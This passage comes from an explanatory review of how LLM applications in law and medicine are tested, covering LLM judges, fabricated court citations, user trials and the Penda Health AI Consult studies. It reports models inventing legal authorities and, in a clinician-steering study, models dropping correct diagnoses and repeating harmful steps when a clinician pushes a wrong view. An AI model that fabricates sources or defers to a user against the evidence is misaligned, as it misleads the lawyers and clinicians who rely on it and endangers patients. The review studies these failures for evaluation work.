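The researchers, from the contract software company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services, also suggest letting LeMAJ approve good answers so that lawyers read only the rest. They estimate that this would save up to 50% of review time on the private contracts. A correlation of 0.26 is a weak basis for skipping half the review, so a firm would first have to measure how many wrong answers LeMAJ approves. In further experiments, a jury of fine-tuned models performed best, while a single fine-tuned model offered the best balance of performance and cost.

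Most other legal evaluators are reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models. *LexReward* (2026) trained several to judge the style, legal content and reasoning of answers. Muhakim, from *Mecellem Models* (2026), scores Turkish legal text on five qualities. These models could serve as evaluators in a test, but a model that is useful for training isn't necessarily reliable enough to approve a product.

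The broadest comparison favours general-purpose models. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on choosing the better of two answers to Chinese legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 86.9% of the time, and the best fine-tuned judge 78.3%. Part of that gap is because the fine-tuned judges were small. The best of them, built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, beat the ordinary Qwen3-8B by about 2.6 points. This fits the medical finding that fine-tuning can improve a small model without making it as good as a frontier model.

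Legal knowledge alone didn't help. LegalOne-8B, a model trained for legal work, scored 74.7%, slightly below the ordinary Qwen3-8B, and on legal drafting it was barely better than guessing. Reference answers helped a great deal. They raised Claude Opus 4.7 to 91.8% and the much smaller Qwen3-14B from 77.8% to 86.1%, nearly level with Claude without one. Writing reference answers is therefore probably a better use of lawyers' time than training a judge. (All these percentages may be a little high, because the researchers used a model to propose the better answer and kept only the pairs on which a person agreed.)

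### How well LLM judges match lawyers

Several studies from 2026 compared LLM judges with legal experts, and the results follow much the same pattern as in medicine.

| Study | What the judge decided | Agreement with legal experts |
|---|---|---|
| *LexPilot* (2026) | Narrow checks on consultations with laypeople | Kappa 0.85 |
| *LexRubric* (2026) | Whether open-ended answers met rubric items | Kappa 0.59 |
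| *AppellateGen* (2026) | Outcome and quality of draft appeal judgments | Kappa 0.45 on the outcome; correlations of 0.45 to 0.77 on quality |
| *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) | Whether selected passages explain a human rights ruling | Kappa mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |

In *LexPilot*, the two human experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.91, so the judge was nearly as consistent as they were. The other three samples were small, with 50 tasks, 50 cases and 30 documents. The human rights study compared its judges with a single expert and warns that its figures are unreliable.

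*LP-Eval* (2026) shows that a judge's average agreement with experts can be misleading. Its judge, GPT-OSS, rated short statements of legal rules and agreed with two experts almost as well as they agreed with each other (Gwet's AC1 of 0.91 and 0.93, against 0.94). However, the judge found no significant difference in quality between statements drawn from well-established cases and those drawn from recent ones, although the experts did. Lawyers most need help with recent cases. Two other judges, including the legal model SaulLM, gave every statement the maximum score.

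Juries of several models may be more useful in law than they were in the medical studies. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built on German law exams, cites earlier work in which pooling three models raised agreement with examiners by up to 0.15 in weighted kappa over the best single model. The gain came when the models had the full grading material, so it may not hold for open legal advice.

### Lawyers' duties and court sanctions

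Lawyers still have a duty to check an application's output after it has passed a test. In the United States, the American Bar Association's Model Rules require lawyers to be competent (Rule 1.1) and candid with the court (Rule 3.3). Verma explains that this means verifying before filing that each authority supports the claim. Singapore's guidance calls for active human review of high-risk uses such as court submissions, according to the Blavatnik School of Government (2026).

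Courts enforce the duty with sanctions. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Liu and colleagues have since found more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, and the number grows every year. Judges have become harsher. A federal court in Indiana wrote in 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", and other courts have dismissed cases or required people to disclose their use of AI.

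The duty may extend to the other side's citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court refused to order a lawyer who had filed invented citations to pay the opposing side, partly because the opposing lawyers hadn't noticed that the citations were invented either.

Better models haven't solved the problem by themselves. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models. The share of citations that were invented or attached to the wrong case fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. At 6.6%, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one bad citation, if the errors were independent.

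Inventing an authority is therefore an obvious hard gate for any application that drafts court documents, and so is misstating a real authority on a point that decides the case. These gates matter even more if the public will use the application, because people who represent themselves usually can't afford a commercial database and account for a growing share of the filings with invented citations.

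### Confidential test data

A law firm's most realistic test cases are its clients' own questions and documents, which it must keep confidential. Removing names often isn't enough, because the terms of a large merger or the facts of a dispute can identify the client. Sending such material to an outside LLM judge also discloses it to another company. Some firms keep the whole system in-house for this reason. Lianhe Zaobao's *Lawyers* describes one in Singapore that runs its own AI tool on its premises. A firm could also run a downloadable judge on its premises, as a hospital could.

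Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn. Enguehard and colleagues kept their contract data private and released only material from the public set, so nobody else can check the result on the private contracts, which was weaker and more realistic. Public research relies heavily on court opinions, exam questions and published contracts. Advice to clients, negotiation and strategy leave few public records, so an application could do well on everything researchers can share and still fail at those tasks.

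A firm can work around part of this by having lawyers write fictional matters based on the kinds of problems they see, and by keeping a small set of real matters for in-house lawyers to score. The fictional matters will probably be too tidy, like the cases physicians invent, so the firm should compare results on the two sets before relying on the fictional one.

### How the legal evidence compares with the medical

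The most important question is whether an LLM judge catches the errors that would harm someone, and the legal evidence on this is weaker than the medical evidence. Medical researchers have compared LLM judges with physicians on hundreds or thousands of outputs, and several report how many unsafe outputs the judge missed. Legal comparisons tend to be smaller, and most report only overall agreement. Many of the 2026 studies also concern Chinese law, so their results may not apply to an English contract or an American brief.

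Citation checking is the exception because testers can plant a wrong case or page in a real document and know exactly what the evaluator should find. The results from Verma and from Liu and colleagues are therefore at least as informative as most medical studies of planted errors, and they support using models to direct a lawyer's attention to doubtful citations. A firm has little published evidence on evaluating the quality of advice, so it will have to compare its evaluator's judgments with those of its own lawyers.

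## Testing with users, reporting the results and re-testing after release

An application can answer every test case well and still fail in use, because test cases leave out the person who uses it. A patient may not mention an important symptom, a nurse may type a wrong guess that the chatbot repeats, and a doctor may dismiss a correct warning. Testers miss these failures when they paste in a complete case and have an evaluator score one reply.

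### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios. They chose what the patient should do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action, and four others supplied the lists of relevant conditions. The researchers assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

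The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, and ran 300 conversations in which an LLM played the participant.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

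In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they were given the whole scenario. In roughly a third of conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the participant left it out of their final answer. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, compared with 39% of those participants listed, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

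Part of the problem was what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave incomplete information. But the models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The simulated users were a poor substitute for people. They did better than people and varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. Their scores also barely predicted people's. Where simulated users scored 10 points higher on the course of action, people scored only 2 or 3 points higher, and the two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. Exam questions on the same conditions predicted people's scores no better. In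 several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, and all three models are long out of date. A current model may well ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss of information, but it's less clear that people would get better at choosing among its suggestions. The participants were also only imagining their symptoms. The percentages are therefore no guide to a current product, but the design is worth copying. It is also cheap, because the participants cost about £2,900 in total, at £2.25 each, and the trial needed doctors mainly to write the scenarios and the answers. A hospital that copies the trial should keep the control group, because otherwise a chatbot whose users choose correctly 43% of the time would look terrible even if people without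 it do no better.

### Clinicians who steer the model

Professional users pose a different problem because they often tell the application what they already think. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested how this affects eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first worked on the case without clinician input. It then got the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and was told to do its own analysis anyway.

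When the clinician's list was an expert one, the share of runs in which the model included the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and all 21 configurations improved. Some of that gain is copying, since the expert list contained the answer. When the list was misleading and left the answer out, the share fell by an average of 5.4 points, ranging from almost no change for Gemini 3 Pro to a fall of 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

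The misleading input also contained next steps that could hurt the patient, which clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. These percentages suggest that there were only 27 potentially fatal steps. A step counted if the model repeated it in any of 20 runs, so a step that appears in 5% of runs has a 64% chance of being counted (1 − 0.95²⁰). If a step counts only when the model repeated it in more than half of its runs, the average across all models falls from 32.1% to 5.3%, though GPT-4o's figure is still 29.6%.

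That difference suggests a safeguard: run each case many times and keep only the recommendations that most runs agree on. The filter also discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps, and 20 runs cost 20 times as much as one. A cheaper measure was to include a sentence admitting uncertainty in the clinician's message. Such prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy in the three models tested and sharply reduced the repetition of mildly and moderately harmful steps. They did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous ones.

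The researchers then had the simulated clinician argue for a diagnosis. When the clinician argued for the correct one, GPT-4o switched to it every time, while GPT-5 with reasoning turned on switched only 26% to 28% of the time. When the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned the correct one 97% of the time, compared with 6% to 7% for GPT-5. GPT-4o would have received a perfect score on a test that checked only whether the application accepts correction.

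No live clinicians took part in these conversations, and stronger models have since replaced most of those tested. A team can still use the method by running each test case three times, once without an opinion, once with a correct opinion and once with a wrong one. For the triage chatbot, the third version might have the nurse add "probably just anxiety" to a description of a heart attack. If the advice changes from urgent to routine, the test has found a failure that the version without an opinion would have missed.

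### Expert probing and simulated conversations

In expert probing, a clinician or lawyer has a long conversation with the application and tries to make it fail, for example by getting it to send a patient with chest pain home. Unlike a fixed test case, the expert can react to the application's replies and try a new approach when one doesn't work. The team saves the whole conversation and adds it to the test set once a second expert confirms that the result is a failure.

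Probing also finds faults in how a product fits into users' work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during visits at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's clinical and IT staff tried to break the tool before release. They found a fault that scoring single outputs would have missed: closing one alert made the tool check the next section before the clinician had finished writing it, which set off a run of inappropriate warnings.

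Experts can hold only so many conversations, so some teams have one LLM play the user and another score the result. VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, does this for chatbots that may meet suicidal users. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe the current version. It has 100 invented users, 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk, and the developers recommend two conversations with each. An LLM judge then works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, on five topics:

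- whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk
- whether it asked about them directly
- whether it guided the user to human help
- whether its tone was supportive
- whether it kept to the limits of what an AI should do

Within each topic, the most serious questions come first, and the first failure determines the rating. The developers therefore know which behaviour caused a bad rating without relying on the judge's explanation.

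Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version against clinicians. Three of six clinicians independently scored each of 90 simulated conversations. Agreement among the clinicians, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, and agreement between the LLM judge, GPT-4o, and their consensus was 0.81. When the researchers counted the judge as one more rater, alpha was 0.76, so the judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

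For a safety test, a judge's sensitivity matters more than its overall agreement with the consensus. The four LLMs that Bentley and colleagues tested as judges caught between 77.4% and 84.9% of clinicians' "High Potential for Harm" ratings, so even the best missed about one in seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest agreement, at 0.82, but the lowest sensitivity. GPT-5.2 had the highest sensitivity, with an agreement of only 0.78. The differences are small, but a team that chose its judge by overall agreement would have picked the one that missed the most high-harm ratings.

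The simulated users were the weakest part. Clinicians found their communication repetitive and only "somewhat realistic". The developers had told each user how openly to talk about suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched that instruction only 36.5% of the time. This mismatch matters because people who hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest to recognise. The current version has ten times as many simulated users, which are meant to write more like people. It needs its own comparison with outside clinicians, since Spring Health employed all six raters.

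VERA-MH also scores only the chatbot's text. It ignores pop-ups, timers and any handover to a human, and treats every conversation as the user's first. A chatbot might fail even though its interface displays a crisis line, or pass even though it handles a user badly over several weeks. With 30 high-risk users and two conversations each, even a perfect result would still be consistent with a failure rate of 5%. Simulated conversations are good for finding failures and comparing versions, but given the results of the Oxford trial, it would be unwise to use their scores to predict how people will fare.

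### AI Consult in Kenya

At Penda, researchers studied an LLM application in ordinary care. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship, saw most of the patients. The application, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read the record as they filled it in and return a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge, but the clinician still made the decision.

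In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The two groups handled 39,579 visits (the sum of the group totals; the paper's abstract gives 39,849). A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models score the records. The table shows how much lower error rates were in the group with AI Consult.

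| Type of error | Physicians' ratings | GPT-4.1's ratings | o3's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the physicians' figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

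Reviewers see only what the clinician wrote, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note can remove an apparent error without changing the patient's care. This probably explains some of the large effect on history-taking, but less of the effect on treatment, because reviewers could see which medicines the clinician had prescribed.

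The reviewers also disagreed often, with a kappa of only 0.22 to 0.29 when two physicians judged whether the same record contained an error. Since they didn't know which group a record came from, their disagreement shouldn't favour either group, but it tends to make a real difference look smaller. This may be why the LLMs mostly found larger effects. Korom and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that an LLM had already coached the clinicians on the notes that other LLMs then scored. The ratings can't separate the two explanations, so the physicians' figures are safer to quote.

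Patients' reports showed no clear benefit from the AI. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' behaviour was a misleading guide to the quality of care. Those given an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they had got the medicine they wanted.

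OpenAI funded this study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was more independent and measured patient outcomes directly. It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Six Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know which group each patient was in, judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

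Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so its results make a large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a small one. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

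The records improved, as in the first study. With AI Consult, the odds that the panel would rate a treatment plan as appropriate were 1.71 times as high. Better records and fewer apparent errors are therefore weak evidence that patients recover more often, at least over two weeks.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. Testing outputs alone would not have shown how clinicians responded to the advice. Trials like this are becoming less rare. Agweyu and colleagues cite two others from 2026, one of a primary care chatbot and one of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care.

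### Silent running and staged release

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the application works on real cases and logs its outputs, but nobody treating the patient sees them. A team can measure how often alerts would appear and have experts check a sample, with no risk that bad advice will influence care. Penda also ran AI Consult silently for its control group, which allowed a fair comparison. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, which showed that clinicians with the tool were often not seeing its warnings or not acting on them. After Penda made the tool more reliable and started coaching clinicians, the rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the control group.

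During a silent run, the application may detect a danger that the clinician has missed. In Penda's control group, a young adult with chest pain died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts that the clinician could not see. Nobody can know whether showing the alerts would have changed the outcome. Before a silent run starts, the team should decide whether someone will watch the alerts and when that person must step in.

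After silent running, a staged release gives the tool to a few users first. Penda started with half of its clinicians and, in the first month, found a fault that earlier testing had missed. When many people used the tool at once, its responses came too late to be useful. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4.3% that month, which was within the margin of error, and a team that judged it on that result might have abandoned it. In the following weeks, it reduced treatment errors by 12.7%.

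Each stage needs a set number of cases, a review date and someone who can stop the release. In the later trial, an independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend a halt. A hospital might run the triage chatbot silently for a month, then give it to the nurses on one shift, and review every emergency before going further.

Early checks by insiders can be too reassuring. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult in 2024 and found no unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a study led by researchers from outside the company, a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. If that had been the true rate in the audited cases, the probability of finding none would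 have been about 1 in 3,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The tool may have changed between the two checks, but the two groups of reviewers probably also judged harm differently, which is a good reason to bring in outside experts before the tool is used in patient care.

### What a report has to contain

An outsider can judge a test only if the report describes it in enough detail. Several guidelines list what medical studies should disclose: TRIPOD-LLM for research on language models, CHART for studies of chatbots that give health advice, DECIDE-AI for early studies of decision support in live use, and CONSORT-AI for randomised trials. A report on an application tested with both an LLM judge and human experts needs at least the following.

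| Item | What to state | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Application version | Model and release date, settings, instructions, retrieval sources, filters, test dates | The results may not apply to the version now on sale |
| Test cases | Sources, number of each kind, how the team chose them, whether developers had seen them | An easy or familiar set inflates the score |
| Experts | Qualifications, number per output, what they could see, how they settled disagreements | Their scores are the standard for everything else |
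| Evaluator version | Judge model, prompt, rubric version, any training data | A different judge can move the score by several points |
| Agreement by criterion | Raw counts, sensitivity and specificity for each criterion, next to the experts' agreement with one another | A good average can hide a judge that misses dangerous outputs |
| Severe failures | Every one, with the number of cases tested and what the team did about it | "No severe failures" means little without the number of cases |
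| Conflicts of interest | Who paid, who chose the cases and experts, who could stop publication | Readers can look for bias in the right places |

Agweyu and colleagues' paper is a good example of several of these. It identifies the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and its settings, and the full prompt is public. It names the panel's members and gives their qualifications. It also discloses that two of the researchers held stock options in Penda and that OpenAI had provided free computing credits and technical advice for the tool's development.

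A hospital that can't publish patients' records or a vendor's instructions can still give the counts, describe the cases and let an outside reviewer inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Much of the same file will serve as evidence for a regulator. An outsider usually can't compare two products by their reports, because each team chose its own cases and pass marks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists shared reporting standards among the field's unsolved problems.

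### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of the application, used by certain people under certain guidelines. When any of these changes, testers have to repeat part of the test.

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| New underlying model, instructions, retrieval source or filter | Rerun the old cases, test the hard gates on new ones, and have experts score some of the new outputs |
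| New version of the judge | Rerun the judge on outputs that experts have already scored |
| Changed medical guideline or, in law, a new ruling | Have experts correct the affected reference answers and labels, then rerun the application and the judge |
| New users, such as patients instead of nurses, or a new hospital or language | Write new cases and repeat the user test with the new group |
| A serious incident | Add the case and several variants to the test set, and search the logs for similar ones |

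A new judge is much cheaper to check than a new underlying model, since the application doesn't have to run at all.

A vendor may update a model without announcing it, or patients may start asking about a drug that has just been in the news. The Singapore institute recommends that teams prepare for such changes before release by setting aside a regression set (cases to run again after every change) and deciding what will trigger a reassessment.

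A fixed set of outputs with expert labels is the best way to detect drift in the judge. Suppose a hospital keeps 300 old outputs, 100 of which experts marked as unsafe, and the judge used to catch 90 of those but now catches 78. The outputs and labels haven't changed, so either the judge has changed or the drop is due to chance, since LLM judges vary a little between runs. To tell which is more likely, the hospital should look at the individual verdicts. It might find that the judge now misses 14 unsafe outputs it used to catch and catches 2 it used to miss. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. At 5 cents an output, the check costs $15, so the hospital can afford to run it every week.

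Without such a set, a change in the scores is hard to interpret. If the judge flagged 3% of the chatbot's answers last month and 6% this month, the chatbot may have got worse, the judge may have become stricter, or users may be asking harder questions. The hospital can work through the possibilities in order:

1. Run the judge on the old outputs. If its verdicts have changed, fix or recalibrate the judge before doing anything else.
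2. Run the application on the old inputs and score the new outputs with the same judge. If more of them fail, the application has probably changed.
3. If neither has changed, have experts read a random sample of this month's conversations, which may contain questions that the old set doesn't cover.

The third step is worth doing regularly even when the scores look stable, because a fixed test set becomes less useful over time. Guidelines change, developers gradually learn the set's contents, and users start asking new kinds of questions that it doesn't include. The hospital can add newly labelled conversations every few months and keep the original cases as a separate group, so that it can still compare results from year to year.

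User feedback is a useful supplement to expert review but an unreliable way to detect errors. At Penda, clinicians rated only 12.5% of AI Consult's responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports in ten weeks, but a report depends on someone noticing that a patient was harmed and connecting the harm with the visit. Neither ratings nor reports will reveal an error that nobody recognises, so experts have to keep reading some of the conversations that drew no complaint.
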